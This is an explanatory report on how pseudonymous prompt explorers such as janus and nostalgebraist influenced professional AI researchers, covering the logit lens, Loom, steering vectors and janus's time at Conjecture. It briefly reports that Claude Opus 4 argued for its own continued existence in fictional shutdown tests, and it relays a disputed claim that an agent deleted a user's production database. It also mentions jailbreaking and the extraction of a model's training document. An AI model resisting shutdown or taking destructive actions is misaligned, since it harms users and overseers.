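# How pseudonymous prompt explorers influenced professional AI researchers

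## Who are the pseudonymous prompt explorers, and what counts as influence?

Prompt explorers are people who study language models mainly through long conversations with them and publish what they notice informally, on social media, chat servers and forums. The practice took off in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could write respectable essays and poems if someone picked out the better attempts. Many of the best-known explorers write under pseudonyms. Unlike anonymous posting, a lasting pseudonym lets readers compare a writer's claims from one year to the next, and lets the writer build a reputation even though few people know their legal name.

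Some of what these explorers noticed later appeared in AI companies' experiments, papers and safety reports. A few explorers took jobs at research organisations or got access to models that the public could not use. It is harder to establish how much difference they made, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as influence.

### What there was to see

Every chatbot starts out as a base model. The developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts well how a text will continue. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the model needs the steps of long multiplication, and to continue a dialogue, it needs some grasp of how the speakers would behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes base models as having learned to simulate many different characters for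 this reason.

A base model continues documents rather than answering questions, so a question may produce five more questions, as on an exam sheet. To get a useful result, the user has to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with that result. The explorer known as janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial demonstrating Python's sort function. Janus recommended a later base model, code-davinci-002, for original ideas, but warned that users would "have to be more creative with prompting and curation".

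Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. Post-training produces a fairly stable persona, the helpful character that users meet. Some companies trained their assistants to flatly deny being conscious, while Anthropic's Claude 3 models would discuss whether they were conscious after modest coaxing. People who knew base models well could often notice what post-training had added or removed.

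When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, behaviour and safety tests. System cards have grown long. The one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, and a reader built the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Wiki* to navigate it. The cards cover odd behaviour as well as scores. For example, Anthropic refers back to its Claude 4 card for fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when faced with being taken out of service. System cards matter to this history because they put a company's description of its model's behaviour on record, sometimes after outsiders have posted the same thing.

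Outsiders could find model behaviours before professionals did because of how professionals tested models. The papers that introduced GPT-2 and GPT-3 relied heavily on questions with a right answer, such as word analogies from college admission tests. Such questions are quick to score by the thousand and make it easy to compare two models, but they miss behaviour that takes a long conversation to appear. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, describes an example. When two copies of Claude talked to each other freely, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by the thirtieth turn. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before reaching these themes, so that test alone would have missed the behaviour.

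Finding such things took patience and access to an API, the interface through which a paying programmer sends text to a model and gets its output back. The explorer janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, first through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on it, and then through the API. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* retells one of janus's anecdotes, about strange behavior that a benchmark would be unlikely to test. A character in a base model's story produces a magic book and declares that whatever it contains will shape the rest of the tale. The character then writes in the book, and the words do shape the rest of the tale, because they are now part of the text the model is continuing.

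An obvious weakness of the method is that the explorer chooses which continuation to keep and which transcript to post, and readers don't know how many dull ones were discarded. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers, describe coming across this material. Fish saw a snapshot of one such conversation and assumed that it had taken a fair amount of steering. That was a sensible guess, although Fish later got the same kind of conversation with almost no steering. Anima Labs, a nonprofit that explorers founded in 2025, takes the opposite attitude on principle, holding that "isolated evaluations miss most of what's interesting". The thirty-turn case supports the weaker claim that short tests miss some things, at least one of which was interesting enough to include in a system card.

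### The people

The central figure is janus, who also posts as repligate and moire. According to the *Janus* page on cyborgism.wiki, a site that janus helped to build, the name first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. According to a 2023 description, two people published together under the name, so "janus" in the early years may refer to either or both of them. The name is associated with Loom, a tool for exploring many continuations of one text, and with simulator theory, the view that a language model is best understood as simulating many characters rather than as one agent with its own goals.

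The writer nostalgebraist devised the logit lens, a way of reading a model's half-formed predictions between its layers. In the 2025 essay *The Void*, nostalgebraist argued that developers never properly defined the assistant character they were training models to play. Scott Alexander singled out nostalgebraist's partial explanation of why copies of Claude drift into mysticism in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Gwern is an essayist whose site, gwern.net, hosted early experiments with GPT-3. Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory* lists posts from X alongside newspaper articles and academic papers, all in the same format. "Prompt explorer" fits both writers loosely, since each has also done much technical or historical work that involves no prompting.

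The explorer thebes also goes by "theia vogel", and Vogel's LessWrong profile lists both names along with the X account voooooogel. This report later discusses Vogel's work on introspection, meaning whether a model can notice that an experimenter has tampered with its internal activity. Antra Tessera, known as Antra, founded Anima Labs with janus and writes about keeping old models available after companies retire them.

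Two others are further from research by trade or by topic. The X account lefthanddraft belongs to Wyatt Walls, a self-described tech lawyer. In July, Walls (2025) posted about what happens when two models talk in a loop after an opening "Hi", and named the states they fell into. *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* (2025), from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reports that the developer xlr8harder built SpeechMap. SpeechMap tracks how models handle requests for help with controversial speech, and all its data and code are open. This makes it much closer to a conventional benchmark than anything janus does, and easier for a company to check.

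### Where they met the professionals

Most of the contact on record happened in three places. One was the Discord chat server of EleutherAI, a collective formed in 2020 to build and release open language models. Volunteers there worked alongside people who were soon hiring for their companies. The founder of Stability AI recruited much of his first team from the server, and the alignment startup Conjecture, where janus worked until late 2022, also grew out of it.

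LessWrong is a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is its sister site for alignment researchers. Laboratory staff post there too. In January 2026 two Anthropic employees posted *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's document on the values it wants Claude to have, and Marks and colleagues' paper on personas also appeared on LessWrong. Company papers and pseudonymous essays appear there in the same format, and readers have come to treat them as one literature. For example, *LLMs roleplay characters*, an explainer for beginners, recommends nostalgebraist, janus and Anthropic's paper in a single sentence.

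X was the fastest of the three but the worst for reconstructing events, because explorers posted screenshots there, often without the prompt. Bowman and Fish had both seen strange Claude transcripts "floating around the internet", but it wasn't clear what they were.

### Five grades of influence

That last case is influence of a sort, but a feeble one. To keep feeble and strong cases apart, it helps to ask which of these things a professional did with an explorer's observation or idea:

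1. saw it;
2. answered it;
3. used it in an experiment or a paper;
4. credited it by name;
5. did something that would not otherwise have been done.

The grades run roughly from weak to strong, but a case can skip some of them. For example, a researcher can use an idea without ever crediting it, or credit it out of courtesy after finishing the work.

Sam Bowman's account covers the first three. Bowman had seen transcripts in the style of the "infinite backrooms", a project in which copies of Claude talk to each other without supervision, and Jake Eaton, one of the interviewers, recalled a back-and-forth between Bowman and janus. Bowman then wrote test prompts that were "riffing on" the ones online, hoping to get the same apocalyptic prophecy out of the models, but got almost none. An observation can shape an experiment and then fail to replicate in it, so evidence of influence is not evidence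 that the explorer was right. The same interview has a clearer example of an answer. When asked about *The Void*, Bowman called its way of looking at assistants really useful but thought that some details about Anthropic were "a little off".

The LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* gives an example of credit. It cites "Andreas, 2022; janus, 2022" when it introduces the idea that base models learn personas, so janus, a pseudonym, shares the credit with an academic author. The citation doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers got the idea from either source, or already had it and looked up who had written it down first.

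The fifth grade matters most, but nobody can observe it directly because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts a case that involves no pseudonym, in which an outsider named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long document about its own values that Anthropic had used in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was genuine, and in January 2026 the company published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weiss may have pushed Anthropic to publish, or Anthropic may have planned to publish all along and Weiss only disrupted the timing, and the order of events is consistent with both explanations.

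Dates can rule out influence if the professional's work is older than the explorer's post, but they cannot establish it. Better evidence would be a research plan that predates contact with the explorer and changed afterwards, or a researcher's statement that the study would never have happened without the explorer. Even then, the researcher may be misremembering or being polite. Researchers may also have met the same ideas elsewhere. In 2023, critics who found janus's simulator framing helpful overall thought that most people working on language model alignment were already thinking along similar lines. If they were right, the essay may have given researchers a vocabulary more than a new belief, which is a smaller but still useful contribution. Jobs and special access to models are easier to judge, because an organisation has to decide to give them to a particular person.

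Explorers sometimes claim the fifth grade of influence. In *Economics of Claude 3 inference*, antra tessera argues against Anthropic's plan to end ordinary API access to Claude 3 Opus, and takes it as given that exploration by the wider community has already led to successful alignment research. That may well be true, but it needs supporting cases, because it is a premise in an argument for keeping a model available, made by a founder of an institute that studies such models.

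Finding those cases is difficult because much of the contact left no public trace. People swapped ideas in private messages and in Discord channels that search engines do not index. They deleted posts and abandoned accounts. Companies have also retired some of the models these people used, so a sceptic cannot always rerun the prompt. The surviving record tends to be finished work. Kees and Janus (2023) thank at least ten people for comments on drafts of *Cyborgism*, an essay on using base models to assist human researchers. Those acknowledgements show that people read the drafts, but not whether they did anything differently afterwards. Influence that passed through private messages goes uncounted, and anyone can claim private influence with little risk of being contradicted.

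People also tend to credit the best-known name. The *Janus* page on cyborgism.wiki lists three things that people wrongly attribute to janus. One is the shoggoth meme, which depicts a language model as a tentacled monster behind a smiley-face mask that represents post-training. The meme originated with an X user called Tetraspace. The other two are coining the term "Waluigi effect" and writing the long LessWrong post that made it famous, which is by Cleo Nardo. The term refers to the idea that training a model to play one character makes it easier to elicit that character's opposite. Even a correct byline can mislead. By one account, Nicholas Kees conceived and wrote much of *Cyborgism*, and janus mostly supplied background concepts and an appendix.

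The wiki page has a similar error. Its jokey profile box, which gives janus's status as "quasi-fictional", lists janus as a founder of Conjecture, but the founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour.

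## How did they earn credibility without academic credentials?

When a researcher has a doctorate or a university post, a stranger can assume that other experts have examined their work. Readers of a pseudonymous post can't assume that, so they have to judge the work themselves or rely on someone who has. Prompt explorers helped readers most when they published tools and prompts that others could try, because anyone who tried them would notice if they failed. Votes, followers and praise from well-known bloggers brought explorers more readers, but a mistaken post can attract these too. A list of the AI company employees who follow an explorer on X shows only that those employees could have seen the explorer's posts.

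### A name with a history

The name janus has been in use since 2020, alongside others such as repligate, and LessWrong gathers the comments posted under it on a single page, *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. Some of these comments are easier to check than others. In one, janus estimates that a model could identify who wrote a tweet about 10% of the time, after roughly controlling for tweets that gave away the author's name or organisation. In another, janus vouches for an anecdote as an accurate, though not verbatim, retelling of what the researcher Eric Drexler had told janus. Elsewhere, janus suspects that a model in a 2022 Anthropic paper, supposedly one with no RLHF, was not really a base model, and quotes the paper's description of its training. A reader can compare the suspicion with the paper and can try to repeat the tweet test, but has to take janus's word for the anecdote. Because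 the comments are collected under one name, whoever uses it has a reputation to lose, though this doesn't guarantee that the comments are accurate.

Janus's reputation got an AI agent's comment published on LessWrong in about 2024, but neither the moderator nor another reader took that reputation as proof of the comment's claims. The moderator recounted the incident in 2026, in the replies to *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*. The agent, which janus was running, had submitted a comment about experiments on getting post-trained models to behave like base models. The moderator rejected it, but eventually let it through after janus wrote that its factual claims were true and that the agent had really run the experiments. The moderator had not looked hard into whether the experiments took place, and thought the comment resembled the twenty or so submissions a day that the site normally rejects. The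 other reader found the comment interesting but still would not have trusted its results.

### The logit lens

The logit lens required much less trust because readers could run the code themselves. Nostalgebraist introduced the method on LessWrong in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and shared the code in a notebook.

The method relies on how GPT-2 produces its output. The largest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each position in a text, it keeps a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, which passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds a correction *f*(*h*) to the vector *h*, where *f* is the function the layer has learned. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit. To turn these scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their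 total.

Normally the model computes these scores once, at the end. Nostalgebraist computed them early:

1. Run the model on a text and save the vector after every layer.
2. Take the vector from a middle layer and rescale it to a standard size.
3. Multiply it by the same stored token vectors that the model uses at the end.
4. See which tokens score highest, and repeat for the next layer.

Nostalgebraist tried this on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the top token was first "million" and finally a comma, though the real text had "billion". The top tokens usually went from nonsense, to words of the right type, to something close to the final answer well before the last layer.

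Nostalgebraist pointed out that the lens wouldn't necessarily work, because each layer could rotate its vector in some arbitrary way and a later layer could undo the rotation. The model's output would be the same, but the lens would show meaningless tokens. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. They also warned that the vectors probably contain other information that no list of likely tokens would reveal.

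Readers then improved the post. Nostalgebraist had reported that the input word seemed to vanish after the first layer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A reader called Gurkenglas objected that this measure isn't a true distance, since its value can change when the two distributions are swapped. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as with the output. Nostalgebraist did so, found a much smaller jump, and added the new plots to the post. They also showed that the model preserved some rare words, such as "plasma", strikingly well. When someone claimed in the comments that GPT-2 uses a separate matrix for its final step, nostalgebraist showed that this was wrong by pointing to the lines in OpenAI's code that reuse the matrix from the first step.

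A later commenter found that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had described essentially the same technique a few months before nostalgebraist's post, and asked people to consider citing both. The post probably became better known because it had a memorable name, clear pictures and code that worked on the models people cared about.

Professional researchers also found flaws in the lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) builds on the post but calls the original method unreliable. The method gave no plausible predictions for some models, and for one version of GPT-Neo it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. To fix this, the researchers trained a small translator for each layer, which converts that layer's vector into the form the final step uses. Nostalgebraist had already worked on the same weakness in a second notebook, from May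 2021, which covered GPT-Neo and tried a modified decoder that helped a great deal with some models.

The lens remains in use. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues used it in *Latent Introspection* (2026) to find signals in a model's middle layers that had mostly faded by the time the model answered. LessWrong posts were still linking to nostalgebraist's post in July 2026. The highest-scoring post that links to it, with 337 points, is a 2023 essay called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". Links and votes can come from people who doubt interpretability research as a whole as well as from people who rely on the lens, so the better evidence is that researchers ran it, found where it failed and thought it worth repairing.

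### Loom and repeng

Loom shows a language model's outputs, not its internals. Software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so running the same prompt again usually gives a different continuation. Gwern's *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* compares the possible continuations to a tree. An AI Dungeon player can erase a passage and try again, but sees only one branch at a time.

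Janus built Loom to display a language model's continuations of a text as a tree. The user generates several continuations of a passage, picks one to extend, and can return to any earlier point to start a different branch. The user can also edit the text, delete unpromising branches, bookmark interesting ones and save the whole tree. This is useful for research because someone who reads ten continuations of one prompt can see which features recur and which appeared by chance.

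Selecting among continuations can just as easily produce a misleadingly impressive result. With four continuations at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ possible paths, or about a million, and the author publishes one. According to one reader of Scott Alexander's blog, janus usually dealt with this by stating the amount of selection in bits. Choosing one continuation out of four is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so ten such choices make 20 bits. Another reader thought this undercounted. If an author gets a good story with 4 bits of selection, spends hours on a hundred alternatives, finds nothing better and publishes the first story, the author has chosen from more than a hundred options, which is over 6 bits. A third reader replied that janus did count the choices made along the way. Publishing the saved tree would show the selection better than any single number, because readers could look at the rejected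 branches.

Loom found a modest audience. celeste (2023) released *Loom*, a version for the note-taking program Obsidian. That version has had 6,302 downloads over 59 releases, though some of those are presumably the same people updating. The downloads show that people outside janus's circle found the idea worth trying, but not that they learned anything true with it.

Thebes's repeng (2024) is a code library for making steering vectors. A steering vector is a pattern that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activity to push its output towards some topic or mood. The experimenter can scale the vector to set the strength of the effect. To make a vector for cats, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a model pairs of prompts, one asking it to talk about cats and the other asking it to talk about anything, with many different openings for the reply. They recorded the internal activity for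 both prompts in each pair and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main direction in which the activity differed. They then checked that a model with the cat vector would start discussing cats unprompted.

A tool like repeng can earn trust quickly, in large part because users would find out within minutes if it did not work. The library made an existing method convenient to use, one that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues credit to papers from 2023. Their paper is poor evidence of wider adoption, because its first author also wrote repeng.

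### Scott Alexander's endorsement

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large readership that includes AI researchers. In September 2022 he published *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, which introduced janus ("pseudonym by request") as someone who worked at Conjecture. This gave readers a substitute for credentials, because they knew that a writer they trusted had dealt with janus and that an alignment company had hired janus.

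Readers could check only some of the claims in Alexander's post. Anyone with access to two versions of GPT-3 could repeat janus's test of asking each for a random number. The older version's answers varied, while the newer one, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, almost always gave 63, or strongly favoured some other number if the wording changed. Alexander also quoted a Harry Potter story in which the characters seem close to realising that a machine is writing them. He admitted that this was a "rigged demo", since janus had used Loom to pick a favourite version and Alexander had then quoted the best parts. Readers had no way to check a story he passed on from janus about an OpenAI project that rewarded GPT-3 for cheerfulness until it wrote about nothing but wedding parties.

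All three reached the same large audience, and commenters helped check them. Alexander had written that the newer model gave 63 a probability of 36% but chose it more often than that. Readers explained that this depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1 the model would say 63 about 36% of the time, and at lower temperatures more often. Alexander had also blamed excessive optimisation for the newer model's habit of replying that a question had no definitive answer. A commenter who evidently worked on the model's training disagreed, explaining that some raters had liked such replies in certain settings, that the model had generalised too far, and that the developers were working on it. Other readers would not have seen this correction if Alexander had only discussed the model privately with janus.

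In *Janus' simulators*, Alexander (2023) went further and said he had changed his mind. He had thought ChatGPT's training had turned it from a simulator into something that answers questions, but after reading janus and nostalgebraist, he thought it was still a simulator, now playing a single character. He was less sure that this helped with alignment and wondered whether it added anything to thinking about agents directly, so he was vouching for a description of language models rather than a research programme.

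*Janus*, an index page for the blog's archive, lists five posts that mention janus, the last from February 2026. In the one from December 2025, Alexander recommended an analysis by "Antra and Janus" of what it costs to keep old models running, without explaining who they were. By then, janus no longer needed the association with Conjecture to be credible. This is convenient for regular readers, but it also means that they can trust janus's claims about a quite different subject because of the 2022 observations.

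Public corrections help readers judge a writer's accuracy, even if they look bad at the time. Janus's post on mode collapse, for example, has a public correction about how the model had been trained. Forum discussion can also show that an idea is good even if its name is poor. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, agreed with a critic of janus's post "Simulators" that language models are predictors and probably don't run simulations step by step. He thought that janus should maybe have picked another word, but that the post captured "the most surprising development of the past few years".

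### The dispute over the "LLM whisperers"

By 2026 the explorers' reputation was in dispute. Vendrov began the thread with Davidad, a safety researcher known for ambitious plans to build a formal model of the world. Davidad believed that recent models had learned what it means to be good, which would make alignment much easier. Vendrov thought that Davidad and janus had both reached this view mostly by talking to models, Davidad for thousands of hours, and that both believed existing benchmarks could not measure what they had found. Either they were right, which would be enormous news, or the models had misled two people who knew them unusually well.

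If people can only check a claim by spending a thousand hours with a model, it is hard to verify independently, because they go through the same process that may have misled the person who made it. The moderator suspected that talking to AIs so much had warped janus's judgement. Another participant thought that if janus was mistaken, it was more likely from having grown to love the models. The participant compared this to economists who grow too fond of capitalism but still understand it far better than most people.

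One participant replied that janus's circle had "very much earned their badge" as LLM whisperers, because the things they could do with prompts were "something else". Another asked for examples, such as programmers who got better code out of the models or artists who got better art. This participant had only seen models that "go a bit crazy and say weird stuff", and thought the scene looked like a creative dead end.

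A third offered the explanation that a clever prompt could make a huge difference with base models, but post-training now makes models write like experts by default, so the skill is less useful. If that's correct, the whisperers did earn their reputation, but partly for a skill that has since lost much of its value.

Someone first defended janus's group by citing jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Another participant pointed out that Pliny, the leading jailbreaker, did not seem to belong to the group, and that good jailbreaking requires measuring whether the model still performs well afterwards, which the group didn't appear to do. The defender had no examples to hand and conceded that the sceptics might be right.

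A later, better reply said that the group is good at diagnosing why models fail for particular users. According to the reply, people who curse at Claude as they would at broken software get worse results, and more so with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher could test that by giving a model the same tasks in polite and hostile wording and having someone grade the results without knowing which wording was used. The same reply also quoted janus's much wilder suspicion that Opus 4.6 had deleted a user's production database on purpose, or at least subconsciously, because it was "angry and hurt". Janus's post included the agent's own account, in which it described guessing and not reading documentation. That account may be unreliable, but it explains the deletion without anger, and it's hard to see what result would have counted against janus's version.

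The sceptic's standard was also somewhat unfair, because explorers mostly claim to notice what models do, which is a different skill from getting useful work out of them. They have had some successes at this, such as the repetitive random numbers and the strange conversations between copies of Claude, which Kyle Fish at Anthropic later got with almost no steering. The logit lens easily meets the engineering standard, but it was the work of nostalgebraist, not janus's circle. The sceptic is mostly right that janus's circle has shown few practical results, but wrong if the complaint extends to explorers in general.

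### The comparison with AIDS activists

The sociologist Steven Epstein studied a much more consequential case of outsiders winning over scientists. In a 1995 article, "The Construction of Lay Expertise", and a book the following year, he described how American AIDS activists changed how researchers tested drugs. In the late 1980s many trials gave some patients a placebo, or barred them from taking other medicines that might keep them alive. Activists, many of them with no scientific training, argued that these rules were cruel and produced bad data, because desperate patients broke them. Some patients had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, and some shared their drugs with others. By the early 1990s activists sat on the committees of the main government-funded network for AIDS trials.

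Epstein attributed AIDS activists' credibility to four things. They learned the language of the field well enough to discuss virology and trial design with specialists. They established themselves as representatives of people with AIDS. They combined moral arguments with scientific ones, as in the case against placebos. And they gained allies with credentials by taking sides in an existing scientific dispute over whether trials should use uniform groups of patients or the more varied mix that doctors actually treat.

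Parts of this fit the explorers well. Nostalgebraist could discuss matrices and divergences with any commenter. Janus and others joined an existing argument about whether tests with right answers capture what matters about a model. Antra's case for keeping old models available combines a claim about research with moral concern for the models, much as the activists combined scientific and moral arguments.

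But the activists had leverage that explorers lack. A trial can't succeed without patients who enrol and follow the rules, so researchers had practical reasons to listen, whereas an AI company can generate as many conversations as it likes without janus's help. The activists could also speak for people who could agree, complain or choose someone else. When an explorer says what a model wants, nobody can confirm that the model chose them to speak for it, and asking the model is only weak evidence because its answer depends on the prompt.

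The two groups also made different kinds of claims. Activists mostly argued about how to run drug trials, and they had first-hand knowledge of how patients behaved in them. Explorers mostly make claims about what models do, which a company can often check in an afternoon, whereas testing a change to a drug trial could take years. A researcher who doubts an explorer's transcript therefore has less need to decide whether the explorer is trustworthy, if the prompt is public and the model is still available.

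## What happened when a research organisation hired them?

An employer can't resolve its doubts about an explorer by rerunning a prompt, because it is paying for future work. The best-documented hire was janus, who worked for Conjecture, a London alignment startup, for part of 2022. Within the year, Conjecture's founders had decided that they had spent too long on janus's main essay.

### How janus came to work there

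Conjecture, announced in April 2022, was unusually well suited to hiring a prompt explorer. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers. It offered pay competitive with the big technology companies, accepted Alignment Forum posts as job applications, and planned to publish mainly on that forum.

It isn't clear that janus applied this way. The unreliable profile box on the *Janus* page lists janus as an administrator at EleutherAI. If that is right, the founders had probably watched janus work for a year or more, and they would have learned more from that than from any application. The company presumably also knew who janus was, even though readers knew only the pseudonym, so hiring janus asked less of it than hiring a stranger would have.

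The founders seem to have wanted a particular idea, the view of models like GPT as simulators. Developing it was the first research direction in the launch announcement, which came out five months before the essay itself. The announcement linked to some preliminary thoughts and promised a series of posts.

### What the job added

*Simulators* came out in September 2022, with a note that janus had done the work while at Conjecture. Janus later wrote that the ideas had mostly formed two years before the post, which puts them in 2020, before the company existed. Janus also had a hobby of getting GPT-3 to do interesting things, which Scott Alexander described as "suspiciously similar to their work" in the post that Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) read aloud.

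So the job's main effect was to get Janus to write. Janus has said that the post would probably not exist if other people had not insisted on it. This is rare evidence that influence made a difference, although here the professionals influenced the explorer. Janus did not say who insisted. Colleagues at Conjecture seem most likely, since they had already promised the series in public, but friends outside the company may have pushed for it too.

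Janus also got feedback on the drafts. The post thanks eight people, at least three of whom worked at Conjecture: Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Lee Sharkey. Another was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at a different organisation. Janus wrote far more than the post contains and kept cutting it to what seemed most urgent. At one stage janus tried to avoid writing it by hand by giving GPT-3 an outline to continue. Some of the model's passages remain in the finished post in a distinct style, with a link to the prompt, the full output and figures on how much selection went into them.

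Janus had previously thought about much of the post's subject without words. Having to pick words made the ideas clearer and easier to build on, but it also sometimes narrowed them to one way of looking at the subject, which janus disliked. Afterwards people kept asking janus to explain or defend the post, and janus found it dull to keep repeating a two-year-old version of the same thoughts.

Employment could also have kept some work from the public. Conjecture did not disclose its research by default, and before sharing anything it checked internally for information that might be dangerous to spread. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any of janus's work went unpublished as a result.

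*Simulators* was meant to be the first post in a series, but janus warned in introducing it that there might not be many more, and later admitted to lacking the motivation to write much more on LessWrong that built on it. The other well-known post from janus's time at the company is "Mysteries of mode collapse", from November 2022, about models that lose variety in their outputs. Janus left late that year. In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main direction, Cognitive Emulation, which aimed at systems with predictable limits. The founders had written the previous November about narrowing the company to a single agenda, so the change of direction and janus's departure may be connected, but the dates alone don't establish that.

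### Conjecture's own verdict

On 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) published *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months. They thought *Simulators* had been popular and hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions, but experienced alignment researchers, who already had their own intuitions about models like GPT, had not found it helpful. They wrote that the company had "overinvested months of work leading to a single main output" when it could have run short projects that looked for new evidence or tried to settle disagreements between researchers. They had somewhat higher hopes for the mode collapse post, but overall this line of research had moved much more slowly than they expected.

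The founders were critical of nearly all their work, not just janus's. They judged it by whether it had made meaningful progress on alignment, and thought most of it had not. They thought their main interpretability paper, which had nothing to do with janus, had negligible practical value so far, and that they had spent too long polishing it too. They said this was partly because they had overestimated how much polish would help with funders, and partly because they didn't want to embarrass themselves. Some of the months spent on *Simulators* may therefore reflect what the company wanted at the time more than how janus works, though Leahy and colleagues didn't break the time down.

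Their remedy was to work in short sprints and publish rougher results. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly favoured publishing more short experiments. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, was less sure about the sprints. He pointed out that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done it by staring at the problem for long periods, and asked how the company decided what to work on in a two-week sprint. *Simulators* fits Flint's point fairly well, because its ideas took hundreds of hours of prompting and could hardly have come from two weeks of work, although two weeks might have been enough for a rougher write-up.

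Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, was kinder than the founders. He had worried that Conjecture's work would be much worse than it was, and he listed janus's posts among those he had found "pretty thoughtful", though he disagreed with some of what he had read. When the team visited him, he had mainly advised them to publish their ideas so that other people could evaluate them. By that standard, even an essay that experts found unhelpful partly succeeded, because publishing it let them evaluate it.

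### The outside critique and the replies

A harsher assessment came in June 2023, when two anonymous writers published a long critique of the company in the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. One was a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they asked readers to judge the criticisms without regard to their positions. Pseudonymous explorers ask for roughly the same thing, though janus at least had a record that readers could check.

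They considered most of Conjecture's public research low quality. They thought that even taken together, it would not have met the standard for an academic workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper. They complained that the posts left their assumptions unclear, did not say how confident their writers were, and used evidence that looked cherry-picked. *Simulators* was one of their main examples. They gave its framing some credit, especially for helping newcomers, but objected that it ended with speculative claims stated fairly confidently, without rigorous argument or experiments to support them. One was that a model that adopts the persona of a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent.

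The founders thought they had put too much work into making their research easy to follow, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand or evaluate. Both can be right. The critics mostly wanted to know which claims rested on observation and which were guesses, and months of redrafting can improve an essay without making that clear.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece, though they agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. The most useful defence came from a commenter who had never worked there, who argued that the simulators framing had "made a huge difference for lots of people" and that writing down what only a handful of experts know is still a contribution. The commenter also doubted that most of those experts had thought through the details as carefully as janus had. Another unaffiliated reader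 recommended simulator theory as the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. This reader, at least, attached the reputation for that work to janus rather than to Conjecture, and saw less need to follow the company closely after noticing that the two had parted ways.

When pressed in the comments, the critics said they were glad the post existed but would have preferred it to separate claims backed by evidence from hypotheses. They also thought that the Alignment Research Center, a much smaller group, had produced clearer and deeper work in its report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows.

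Janus later took a view close to the sceptics', writing that the post mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things. Janus wrote that it was useful because it pointed these things out to people who had not noticed them and gave people who had noticed them words to describe them. If the post turned out to be janus's most significant contribution, janus would count that as an abysmal failure.

The founders, the critics, the defenders and janus disagree less than their tone suggests. They all more or less accept that *Simulators* helped people who were newer to language models and told the most experienced researchers little. They disagree about how much that is worth, which depends partly on the money and time it took. The critics considered the whole company, which had raised roughly $10 million and had at least 22 staff, and argued that an organisation's successes have to make up for its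 failures. That is a fair way to judge Conjecture, but a poor way to judge the decision to employ janus. The company formed in March 2022 and the post came out in September, so even if both of the people then publishing as janus had worked on nothing else, it would have taken about one person-year, plus the time colleagues spent on drafts. That seems a small investment for an essay that people were still arguing about and recommending the following summer. The founders' complaint makes more sense if it is about alternatives, since a small company in a hurry could have used the same year to run experiments, and *Simulators* contains hardly any.

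### Mentoring at SERI MATS

Janus's next formal role was as a mentor at SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. Its call for applications for summer 2023 listed "Janus", without comment on the pseudonym, alongside researchers with ordinary names, such as Neel Nanda, Owain Evans and Ethan Perez. Scholars could expect one or two hours a week with their mentor during two months in Berkeley. Conjecture was one of the programme's supporters, though janus had left Conjecture by then.

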